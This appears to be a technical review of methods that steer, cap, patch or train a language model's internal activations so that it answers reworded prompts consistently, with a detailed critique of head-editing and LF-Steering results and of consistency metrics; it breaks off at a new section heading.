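# Changing or keeping a language model's internal activations to make its outputs consistent

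## What output consistency means, how it is measured, and where activations can be changed

Output consistency is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer when only something that should not matter has changed. A user may reword a question, put it in another language, mention their own opinion, or ask it late in a long conversation, and the answer often changes when it shouldn't. One family of remedies acts on the model's activations, the vectors it computes inside its layers while processing text. Researchers add to these vectors, limit them, copy them from another run, train the model to reproduce them, or keep them between turns. Whether these methods help depends a good deal on how researchers measure "the same answer", and the usual measures can differ in which of two models they rank as more consistent.

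### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, typically of thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds its output to this vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights, and brings over a weighted sum of the corresponding "value" vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing x for the residual stream at one position as it enters a layer:

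- after attention: x′ = x + the sum of the heads' outputs
- after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token is added. The model can therefore store them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them.

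A change to the residual stream at one position in layer 15, for example, feeds into every later layer and, through attention, into every later token, unless later layers cancel it. Inconsistency can also come from the decoding rule, which may draw tokens at random. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 under each of two wordings of a question, two independent draws, one for each wording, match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, even though the wording had no effect on the probabilities.

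de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, attacked this random part alone. Their method adds a random number to the log-probability of each token, picks the token with the highest total, and reuses the same random numbers for both wordings. Each answer taken singly is as probable as before, but the two answers now tend to coincide. Combined with averaging the model's predictions over several rewordings, the method raised the similarity of answers by more than 10% in some of the four models they tried. At temperature 0, where the decoding rule always takes the most probable token, sharing the noise makes no difference. Many experiments on wording use temperature 0 or close to it for this reason: whatever inconsistency is left comes mostly from the model's own computation, and that is the part that work on activations can hope to reach.

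### Four kinds of consistency

Semantic consistency is output consistency across paraphrases of one question. Most of the evidence is about this kind, and a common objection is that the paraphrases do not mean quite the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to prevent this in *Same Question, Different Answers*. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, a filter removed those that overlapped too much with the original, and two further checks removed any that asked for different information. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

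To measure consistency across irrelevant cues, researchers compare a model's outputs on a clean prompt, which contains only the request, and a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue that should not change the answer. The cue may be a distraction that doesn't suggest any answer. For example, *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) puts a sentence about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The cue may also suggest an answer, as when the prompt mentions that an expert chose option B. If the cue is the user's own view and the model agrees with it even though it is wrong, the failure is called sycophancy.

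Consistency across languages is harder to isolate, since a translation is also a rewording. Many multiple-choice tests score a model by the probability it assigns to the exact text of each option, so a stilted translation of the right option lowers the score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored several phrasings of each option and kept the best. In four open-weight models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, the gap between English and Spanish narrowed, typically because the higher score fell and the lower one rose. At least part of the apparent difference in knowledge therefore came from phrasing.

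Consistency across the turns of a conversation is harder to assess because new information sometimes should change the answer. *DERELAB* (2026) therefore gives models some updates that bear on a conclusion and some that don't. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36.2% of the irrelevant updates in the easy condition, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.1. Models are less steady when the new turn contains a counterargument. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven models by challenging their correct answers. The steadiest, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Counterarguments are relevant to the answer, though, and a model that never changed its answer in response to one would score perfectly on this test but would also reject valid corrections.

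### Measuring agreement, and why it is not correctness

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of all pairs of answers to the same question that match. For example, if a model answers five paraphrases of a question, there are ten pairs of answers to compare.

| | Answers | Matching pairs | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | the same wrong answer five times | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
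| Model B | the right answer three times, one wrong answer twice | 3 + 1 = 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Anyone who selects for agreement picks Model A. This problem arises in practice because real test sets contain many questions that a model always gets wrong. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, points out that such questions show zero variance across phrasings and so make a weak model look stable. Sadrieh therefore computes the variance only over "solvable" questions, which the model answers correctly under at least one phrasing.

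Consistency and correctness tend to go together. Wu and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question on its own and 30 with neutral sentences in front of it, then scored how little the distribution of answers changed. On a set of arithmetic word problems, this score separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.917. (The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.) On high-school statistics questions, the AUROC was only 0.597. Stability is weak evidence of correctness there, as one would expect if models often give the same wrong answer consistently.

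Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, report a similar association across 12,000 instructions, each worded in 11 ways. Instructions with higher mean scores had lower standard deviations, with an R² of 0.70, which they call a scaling law. Some of this is probably arithmetic, since scores stop at 100 and a mean close to 100 leaves little room to vary. All the answers came from one model, Qwen-plus, and another model graded them. Their category of "consistent mediocrity", for instructions whose scores are steady and below the median, may be more useful than the scaling law.

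Raw agreement also counts answers that match by chance. Two people who each answer yes or no by flipping a coin will agree about half the time. Measures such as Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa correct for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports that this correction can reverse a comparison. When models graded other models' answers under reworded instructions, yes/no tasks had higher raw agreement than tasks with a longer scale (0.32 against 0.14) but a lower kappa (0.21 against 0.28).

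Free-text answers need a different measure, because two good answers rarely share every word. The usual approach is to turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model and take the mean cosine similarity over pairs of answers. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. De Mijolla and colleagues used an embedding model to compare answers to 300 reworded questions. Cosine similarity reflects style and topic as well as content. Two answers that differ only in a date or a "not" can score as very similar, so a gain in cosine similarity should not count as a gain in factual consistency without a further check.

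A third common measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across phrasings. It takes little compute, but it can miss changes on individual questions. For example, a model might answer 100 questions under two phrasings and get only questions 1–50 right with the first and only questions 51–100 right with the second. Accuracy is 50% both times, so the standard deviation is 0, even though every question changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

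Sadrieh measured how much brittleness a dataset-level comparison hides. The local span is the gap between a question's best and worst phrasing, averaged over all questions. The global span is the gap between the best and worst phrasing for the dataset as a whole, and it can never be larger than the local span. The share of the brittleness that is hidden is 1 − global/local. In the example just given, the local span is 1 and the global span is 0, so the comparison hides all of it. Across the 11 test datasets and four small models that he trained, the hidden share averaged 54%, so reporting only the best and worst prompt for a benchmark misses about half of the brittleness.

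The natural measure of a cue's effect is how often it switches the model's answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) told models that an AI, an expert, a majority or a student had chosen a particular wrong option. It is better to measure how often a model then picks that option only on questions it got right without the cue, because a rate over all questions includes errors that the model would have made anyway.

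| Model | Picks the wrong option named by the cue | Switches to it after a correct answer without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Gemma | 33.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen | 47.0% | 27.5% |

Claude is marginally steadier than GPT-5.4 on the first column's measure but clearly less steady on the second's. The expert cue had the worst effect in all four models.

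Even an accurately measured switch rate doesn't show which answers a model changed to. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers when the prompt changed, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8. More of Qwen's changes were from one wrong label to another.

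### How sensitive current models are to wording

The large figures that people still cite are old. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing only a prompt's format, such as its separators and capital letters, could shift accuracy by up to 76 points. The same year, Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity was an artifact of scoring. Older evaluations compared the probabilities of fixed answer strings or looked for an answer in a rigid format, so they marked correct answers as wrong when a new prompt changed the phrasing. Across 12 prompt templates on a science benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 0.28 under the old scoring to 0.005 when a second model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

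That result is stronger evidence about accuracy than about consistency. Human annotators in the same study checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of them. The figure was highest, at 88%, for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Faghih and colleagues put that model's accuracy on SimpleQA at about 16%, so most of the unanimous verdicts there were presumably that the model had answered wrongly, as with Model A.

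Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, with deterministic decoding. Average accuracy typically changed by a few points at most, but verdicts on individual questions changed more often. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% by majority vote over all wordings. Yet the vote disagreed with the original verdict on 13.9% of questions, and on 29.7% the wordings led to at least two different verdicts. Where accuracy did not change at all, the highest rate of disagreement with the vote was 23.1%, for Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the factual datasets a verdict could be "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a disagreement need not involve a correct answer. Qwen 3 1.7B had 21.8% disagreement on SimpleQA but 1.1% accuracy, so nearly all of that disagreement must come from the model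 switching between a wrong answer and no answer.

Models that grade other models are even less consistent. Subasic and colleagues gave five such models the same grading task in five wordings, at a temperature close to 0. Repeated runs of one fixed prompt gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Across wordings, kappa fell to an average of 0.40 according to their results table, though their text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. With the prompt fixed and the temperature at 0.7, the models' kappa was 0.39, so ordinary sampling noise reduced agreement about as much as rewording did.

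This result also bears on the work of Hua and colleagues, who relied on a model as judge, but it probably does not overturn their conclusion. Their judge had a reference answer to compare with, human annotators confirmed its verdicts, and Subasic and colleagues found that grading against a reference or supporting evidence was steadier (0.47 to 0.69) than open-ended grading (0.28).

Evidence on models from 2026 is thinner, and it doesn't all point one way:

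- *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of the instructions kept the original label for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of 1,000 tasks.
- *AlienBench* (2026) scored the novelty of creatures that models invented for another planet. Over six wordings Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 6.57, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Each rewording had only ten responses per model, and the wordings were not strictly equivalent: one states that the creature "evolved", and Astra's highest average came from that one.
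- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Its authors add that this does not cover arbitrary rewording. The comparison is also between overall rates, which flips in opposite directions would leave unchanged.

Changing a prompt's wording no longer seems to move a good model's benchmark score by tens of points. It still changes the answers to a noticeable minority of individual questions in the models that researchers have tested properly, though most of those models are at least a generation old. Whether the newest models are as sensitive to wording is unsettled.

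Training on varied prompts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several such methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a gap of 40–57% of performance between the best and worst prompt remained with every method. Asking the model to paraphrase the question before it answers can also lead to more wrong answers. When Faghih and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3 8B on SimpleQA, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but incorrect answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because the model declined to answer less often. Results like these are part of the reason to study the model's internal activations.

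### Five operations on activations

An intervention can act on the residual stream, the output of a single attention head or MLP layer, or the keys and values in the cache. It can also act on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that represents an activation using a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. In this report, h denotes the activation at the chosen place.

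To **add** a steering vector, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets its strength. The vector is a fixed direction, usually the mean difference between activations on two sets of examples. LF-Steering, which adjusts sparse autoencoder (SAE) features so that paraphrases get the same answer, is an example of this method.

Activation capping changes an activation h only when its component along a chosen direction v falls below a floor τ. If v has length 1, the rule is to add max(0, τ − h·v) times v to h. Steering, in contrast, shifts every activation by the same amount.

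**Copy.** Activation patching overwrites h with the activation recorded at the same place in another run, for instance a run on the clean prompt.

Fine-tuning can penalise the distance between a model's activations on two prompts. This changes the model itself, so nobody has to intervene when it runs. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) applies this penalty to a clean prompt and a wrapped version of it. CoIN, an earlier related method, trains the model so that activations are closer together for different phrasings of one example and further apart for different examples.

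CoIN shows that a method can make activations match where it measures them and still leave the outputs about as inconsistent as before. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar its activations were for matching prompts than for non-matching ones. At the answer tokens, where training applied the penalty, the difference was 0.74–0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, before any answer, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models and disappeared on the Llama models. Its answers were mostly no more consistent than those from plain training on varied prompts.

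**Keep.** The system stores activations, normally in the KV cache, and later computation reads them.

People also describe several of these as "retaining" activations, but the word has no settled meaning. It can mean keeping the strongest features of an activation and dropping the rest, which happens within a single pass and stores nothing afterwards. It can mean recording activations from one run for use in another, as patching does and as ACT does with its training targets. The recording then carries over whatever the first run computed, including its mistakes. It can also mean keeping a cache between turns. Apart from rounding, a plain cache gives the same answers as recomputing the conversation from its text, so it affects consistency only if it is compressed, edited or reused in a different conversation.

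## Steering attention heads and sparse features so that paraphrases get the same answer

The most direct way to make a model more consistent through its activations is to add something to them while the model runs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this to the outputs of attention heads in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*. They first published the method in 2024 and believed they were the first to try editing a model for this purpose. An overlapping team, centred on Huawei and Tianjin University, followed with LF-Steering in January 2025. LF-Steering keeps most of the design but changes the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of attention head outputs, and its gains are much larger on two of its five datasets.

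Both teams tested only Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. Three of their five datasets are classification tasks. RobustBOOLQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage. In RobustSST2 the model labels a sentence as positive or negative, and in RobustMRPC it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. GPT-4 wrote 30 versions of each task's instruction, 24 for training and 6 for testing, so a "paraphrase" in these sets is a reworded instruction with the same input. In the other two sets, PopQA_Sport and PopQA_Capital, the question itself is reworded ("What is Ireland's capital?", "The capital city of Ireland is what?").

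### Shifting attention heads

Yang, Chen and colleagues start from pairs of prompts, p and q, that mean the same thing. Each pair has a label c, which is 1 if the model gave both prompts the same answer and 0 if it didn't. Whether the answer was right plays no role. For the classification tasks they sampled 250 pairs of each kind and then took these steps:

1. For every attention head and every MLP, record the output at the last token of p and at the last token of q, and join the two vectors.
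2. Train a linear classifier on four fifths of the pairs to predict c from the joined vector, and test it on the rest.
3. Keep the K components with the highest test accuracy. On RobustSST2, K = 25 worked best, and accuracy declined once K reached 35.
4. For each component kept, compute a fixed vector b and add it to the component's output h, multiplied by a strength α:

b = (mean output on prompts from consistent pairs) − (mean output on all prompts)

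h′ = h + αb, with α = 5

The two kinds of pair are equally common, so the overall mean is about halfway between the mean for consistent prompts and the mean for inconsistent ones, and b is about half the difference between those two means. An α of 5 therefore moves a head's output by about 2.5 times that difference.

The most predictive components were in layers 11 to 32. Those in the first few layers predicted c no better than chance. But Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, and one fifth of 500 pairs is only 100, so the best of a thousand uninformative heads would score about 66% by chance.

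The method assumes that a head whose output predicts the inconsistency also causes it, which is doubtful in general. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for finding the heads behind correct reasoning, reports that many heads encode correctness but very few change the output. Yang, Chen and colleagues ran a control on RobustMRPC. Their edit raised accuracy from 67.15% to 68.62%, whereas editing randomly chosen components lowered it to 61.51% and pushing the chosen components in random directions lowered it to 64.46%. The selection therefore matters for avoiding damage, but the gain over the unedited model is six answers out of 408.

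The classifier has another problem that the paper doesn't discuss. Because it is linear, it adds up evidence from p and evidence from q but cannot test whether the two match. Suppose that a head encodes only the model's answer. The consistent pairs are then yes–yes and no–no, the inconsistent pairs are yes–no and no–yes, and no weighted sum separates the two groups. The classifier can still score well if most consistent pairs share one answer, because it then only needs to detect that answer. In that case, b points partly towards that answer, and adding b would make the outputs more uniform without making the model any better at handling paraphrases.

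The strength α also has to be chosen carefully. On RobustSST2, the unedited model scored 85.66%, with a standard deviation of 4.88 across instructions. Values of 1, 3 and 5 all gave 89.90% accuracy, and values of 1 and 5 also gave the same deviation, 4.54. These identical figures look like a copying error. At 7, the deviation was slightly higher than with no edit, and at 9, accuracy fell to 83.48%.

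### From heads to sparse features

An attention head's output usually mixes several unrelated features, so shifting it also changes features that should stay the same. In *LF-Steering*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore look for individual features to shift.

The first step is to choose a layer, using the same procedure as above but with one classifier per layer instead of one per head. Each classifier is trained and tested on 500 labelled pairs, split 4:1, and the layer with the highest test accuracy is chosen. Layers 17 to 32 had the highest accuracy, while the early layers stayed around 65%.

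Next they train an SAE on the chosen layer, using 850,000 samples of general text. Here h is the layer's activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the 4,096 numbers in the original activation h into 65,536 feature values. Within a single pass, TopK keeps the 192 largest values (0.3%) and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec rebuilds an approximation ĥ of h from those 192 values. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ.

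To find the features that matter, the team takes 500 contrast pairs. In each pair the model answered prompt u correctly and its rewording v incorrectly. They compare the features at the last token of both:

g = mean over all pairs of |z(u) − z(v)|

I = the set of features i with gᵢ > t, where t = 0.1

(The paper prints the second condition as |qᵢ − t| > 0, which is true of almost any number. Its discussion of the threshold only makes sense if gᵢ > t is the intended rule.)

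When a new prompt arrives, the method changes a feature only if it belongs to I and is already active:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + αgᵢ if i is in I and zᵢ ≠ 0; otherwise zᵢ′ = zᵢ. Here α = 20.

The equations end with the changed features, which the decoder presumably turns back into an activation. If that activation replaces h, the model also loses whatever the 192 features did not capture. Adding only the decoded change to h would avoid that loss. The result would be h + α Σ gᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the decoder's direction for feature i and the added term is a steering vector that combines whichever selected features are active for the prompt.

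A small invented example with two contrast pairs and four features shows how the rule behaves:

| Feature | Value with correct answer minus value with wrong answer (pair 1, pair 2) | g | Value in a new prompt | Value after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4, +0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 20 × 0.3 = 7.0 |
| B | −0.4, −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 20 × 0.3 = 6.5 |
| C | +0.05, −0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 (g is below 0.1) |
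| D | +0.6, +0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 (not active) |

Feature B was stronger when the model got the answer wrong, but steering still makes it thirteen times as strong because the formula averages absolute differences and so loses their sign. A feature that fluctuates, up by 0.3 in one pair and down by 0.3 in the next, would also get g = 0.3 and the same boost. Later SAE methods keep the sign. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), for example, subtracts the mean feature value on neutral text from the mean on text that shows the target behaviour.

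The experiments may have used signed differences, in which case the printed formula is a mistake. The paper links to no code that would settle this. However, Yang, Li and colleagues describe the method as enhancing the features it finds, which fits a rule that can only increase them.

The head-editing method compared prompts the model answered consistently with prompts it answered inconsistently. LF-Steering compares correct answers with incorrect ones, so it selects features that change when the model goes from right to wrong. With signed differences, the method would steer towards correctness, with consistency as a by-product. With absolute differences, it would do so only if the selected features tend to be stronger in the correct runs, and the paper doesn't report whether they are.

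Changing only active features can reduce consistency, because two paraphrases may produce nearly the same activation but differ in which features make the top 192. A selected feature that just makes the cutoff is increased by at least 20 × 0.1 = 2, while one that just misses it is not changed. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase, using SAEs trained on GPT-2. Features that are active on most inputs nearly always did. For rare features, the rate was 64.5% when the SAE kept 32 features and 49.7% when it kept 128. Those closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time. LF-Steering keeps more features than any SAE in that comparison, but it uses a much larger dictionary and a different model, so the exact rates may not carry over.

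### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

The table gives accuracy in percent. For the first three datasets, the second number is the standard deviation of accuracy across instructions (lower is better). For the PopQA sets, it is the mean cosine similarity between answers (higher is better).

| Method | RobustBOOLQ | RobustSST2 | RobustMRPC | PopQA_Sport | PopQA_Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.40 ± 10.55 | 85.66 ± 4.88 | 67.15 ± 5.36 | 50.83 / 0.79 | 73.33 / 0.73 |
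| Activation Addition | 55.70 ± 11.63 | 89.44 ± 4.51 | 49.50 ± 17.44 | 57.31 / 0.79 | 73.83 / 0.79 |
| Mean difference (CAA) | 53.90 ± 9.58 | 86.46 ± 4.71 | 68.38 ± 4.77 | 53.78 / 0.79 | 75.03 / 0.81 |
| Head editing | 57.50 ± 5.10 | 89.90 ± 4.54 | 68.62 ± 4.47 | 53.20 / 0.80 | 74.36 / 0.77 |
| LF-Steering | 66.40 ± 3.39 | 90.13 ± 3.14 | 68.38 ± 4.41 | 64.43 / 0.78 | 75.19 / 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.80 ± 3.87 | 91.39 ± 1.94 | 80.14 ± 2.40 | 74.03 / 0.95 | 70.89 / 0.91 |

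Activation Addition (Turner and colleagues, 2023) takes its steering vector from a single pair of contrasting examples, while Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA; Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) averages the difference over many pairs. The LF-Steering team applied both at the layer its own classifier chose. Activation Addition clearly improves results on PopQA_Sport but collapses on RobustMRPC, as might be expected when the vector depends on one randomly drawn example. CAA is steadier, tying with LF-Steering on RobustMRPC and coming within about seven answers of it on the 4,515 cases of PopQA_Capital. The team doesn't mention tuning the strength of either baseline.

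The fine-tuning row comes from the head-editing paper, where Yang, Chen and colleagues trained the same model on 500 examples per task with reworded instructions. LF-Steering's own table omits this row. Fine-tuning is more accurate than every steering method on four of the five datasets, often by a wide margin. The argument for head editing was that it takes less compute, 0.10 to 0.14 GPU hours per task compared with 1.68 to 2.80 for fine-tuning. LF-Steering loses some of that advantage because it first requires training an SAE for the chosen layer, which its team did with eight GPUs and 32,000 training steps.

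The ablations were mostly on RobustBOOLQ:

| Version of LF-Steering | RobustBOOLQ |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66.40 ± 3.39 |
| Randomly chosen layer | 58.40 ± 8.01 |
| Randomly chosen features | 51.10 ± 16.59 |
| Shifting the layer's activation directly, without an SAE | 50.50 ± 9.07 |

Choosing features at random ruins consistency, so the feature selection matters. The choice of layer matters less, since a random layer still gives 12 of the 20 points of accuracy gained. Using SAE features instead of the raw activation helps a lot here and on PopQA_Sport (64.43% against 52.74%), but by less than 4 points on RobustSST2 and hardly at all on RobustMRPC and PopQA_Capital.

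The team also used RobustBOOLQ to explore the threshold t and the strength α. They chose t = 0.1, about where accuracy peaked, and α = 20. The largest gain in the table is also on RobustBOOLQ, and they don't mention a separate validation set.

### Where the gains come from

Yang, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 8.56 points on the three classification sets. Most of this comes from RobustBOOLQ, where accuracy rose 20 points, compared with 4.47 on RobustSST2 and 1.23 on RobustMRPC. Without RobustBOOLQ, the average gain is 2.85 points. LF-Steering gets 89 more answers right than head editing on RobustBOOLQ, two more on RobustSST2 and one fewer on RobustMRPC.

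The unmodified model scores 46.40% on RobustBOOLQ's yes/no questions, which is worse than guessing, partly because of how the test was built. To make the three classification sets, the head-editing researchers ran the unmodified model on each question under six instructions. If the answers differed, they were as likely to sample the rarer answer as the more common one. If the model got every question right under five of the six instructions, it would score 83% on an ordinary test but about 50% on this one. Any change that only moved the errors to other wordings would bring the measured score back towards 83% without making the model more consistent.

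The selection rule can't explain a score below 50%, though. With only "yes" and "no" as answers, the model would get about half of the disputed questions right and presumably more than half of the others. Some outputs were probably neither, or the scoring failed to recognise them, which is the kind of artifact that Hua and colleagues found in older benchmarks. One of the features that LF-Steering boosts on this dataset also suggests a problem with answer format. The team interprets feature 15780 as "looking for answers", and their examples of it are instructions such as "Kindly answer 'yes' or 'no'". A model that attends more strongly to that instruction may answer in the required form more often, which would be useful but isn't the same as understanding paraphrases better.

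A push towards one label could have a similar effect. About 62% of the answers in the original BoolQ dataset are "yes", so a model that always said yes would come within about 4 points of LF-Steering's 66.40%, provided RobustBOOLQ has a similar balance. The RobustMRPC scores look more suspicious. The public validation set of MRPC has 408 pairs, the same number as RobustMRPC, and 279 of them are labelled equivalent. Answering "yes" every time on that set would score 279/408 = 68.38%, exactly the score that both LF-Steering and CAA get on RobustMRPC. This may be a coincidence. Counting the model's yes and no answers would settle it, but neither paper reports those counts.

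*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that steering can work just by favoring one label. On three reasoning benchmarks, a learned steering vector had the same accuracy as a fixed bonus added to one label's score, in every model tested. This is less likely to explain the results on RobustSST2, because positive and negative sentences are about equally common in the original data, so a model that always gave the same answer could not get near 90%.

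The deviations have another weakness besides letting errors cancel out. The model seems to have answered each case only once, under a single instruction, so the six accuracies behind each deviation come from different questions. Every accuracy that the two papers report for RobustMRPC corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 408 (274 for the unmodified model, 280 for head editing and 279 for LF-Steering), and the RobustSST2 scores fit 872 cases in the same way. If the teams had run every question under all six instructions and averaged the results, most scores would not match a whole number of correct answers.

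If that is right, even a perfectly consistent model would show some deviation, because some groups of questions are harder than others. With 408 cases there are about 68 per instruction, and at 68% accuracy, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points. The unmodified model's 5.36 on RobustMRPC is within that range, so the fall to 4.41 is not evidence of better consistency. On RobustBOOLQ, chance accounts for just under 4 points. The deviation there fell from 10.55, well above that level, to 3.39 with LF-Steering, which is below it. The instructions therefore affected accuracy before steering, and any remaining effect is too small to detect. This is the best evidence for the method, although a model that mostly answered "yes" would produce the same pattern.

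On PopQA_Sport, the method raised accuracy by 13.6 points, or more than 500 additional correct answers, while the similarity between answers, which is the paper's measure of consistency, fell from 0.79 to 0.78. Fine-tuning raised similarity to 0.95 on the same questions, so a large improvement was possible. One would expect the method to improve accuracy without improving consistency, because its contrast pairs set correct answers against wrong ones. On PopQA_Capital, fine-tuning made the model less accurate than the unmodified one but much more consistent (0.91 against 0.73). The method's average improvement of 0.045 in similarity, which Yang, Li and colleagues report for the two PopQA sets, comes entirely from PopQA_Capital.

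Steering for one task could harm others, so both teams tested their methods on two classification sets and two summarisation sets, with 500 examples each. Neither method did visible harm. With LF-Steering, accuracy went from 70.0% to 70.6% on news categorisation (three more correct answers) and from 88.6% to 89.6% on film reviews (five more). The tests didn't measure consistency on these other tasks.

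### Evidence from newer models

Experiments on one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 can show that steering a few dozen heads or a set of sparse features changes how that model responds to reworded instructions, but not that the same layers or features matter in another model. Feature 15780 exists only in one SAE for one layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so anyone repeating the experiment on another layer or model has to train or find a new SAE and redo every later step. Newer models may also have less room to improve on these measures, since average accuracy changed little in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. Neither steering paper reports how often individual answers flip.

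No one seems to have directly replicated either method on a newer model. Some later work on paraphrases uses fine-tuning instead. *RoParQ* (2025), for instance, trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about reworded questions. This raises a consistency score, which is based on the deviation of accuracy, from 2.186 to 2.629.

The closest thing to a test of feature steering on a newer model is *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a study of MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The researchers collected 158 cases in which rewording a question flipped the model's yes/no answer, and found one SAE feature, number 3818 in layer 17, that tracks how the question is framed. Removing the feature's contribution recovered 45% of the margin between "yes" and "no" on average and fully reversed 15% of the flips. Clamping the feature while the model ran cut the flip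 rate by a relative 31%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. These results are more modest than LF-Steering's headline figures, but they are better evidence about consistency because the flip rate counts changed answers to the same question.

An example from their companion paper, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), shows why the sign of a feature difference matters. The model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" with a margin of 8.75, but no to "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, with a margin of −0.625. Feature 3818 was 0 for the first wording and 268 for the second. Sadanandan and Behzadan subtracted the feature's contribution from the second run, which raised the margin to 2.0 and restored the "yes". Under LF-Steering's printed formula, the same difference would be +268. The method would then add to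 the feature whenever it was active, which here is only in the second run, so the correction would go in the wrong direction.

A model that changes its answers less often is not necessarily better. In *PSF-Med*, MedGemma-27B changed its answers to rephrased questions less often than the 4B version (9.4% against 18.2% on questions about whether a finding is present). But it also gave the same answer 85.0% of the time when a blank image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66.4% for the 4B version. Some of the 27B model's consistency probably comes from paying less attention to the image. Clamping feature 3818 instead made the model rely less on the text alone.

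In the companion paper, the two researchers trained small adapters, which change about 0.1% of the model's parameters, to give paraphrases the same answer. When the training rewarded only agreement, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and accuracy fell to chance. Adding a term for correct answers prevented this. The flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%. These adapters were in layers 15 to 19, around the feature the researchers had found, but adapters in layers 0 to 10 reduced the differences between paraphrases further. The layer where an inconsistency is easiest to detect may therefore not be the best place to correct it, which would be a problem for any method that uses a classifier to decide where to intervene.

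## Does a steering vector work on new languages, tasks and models?

Yang and colleagues tested both of their methods, head editing and LF-Steering, on English prompts and a single model. A steering vector that works in such a test could still fail on new questions of the same kind, on a different task, in another language or in another model. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others. Like an SAE feature, a vector is specific to one model, so transfer to a new model means that the same method for finding a vector works when repeated on that model.

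### Steering English answers towards another language

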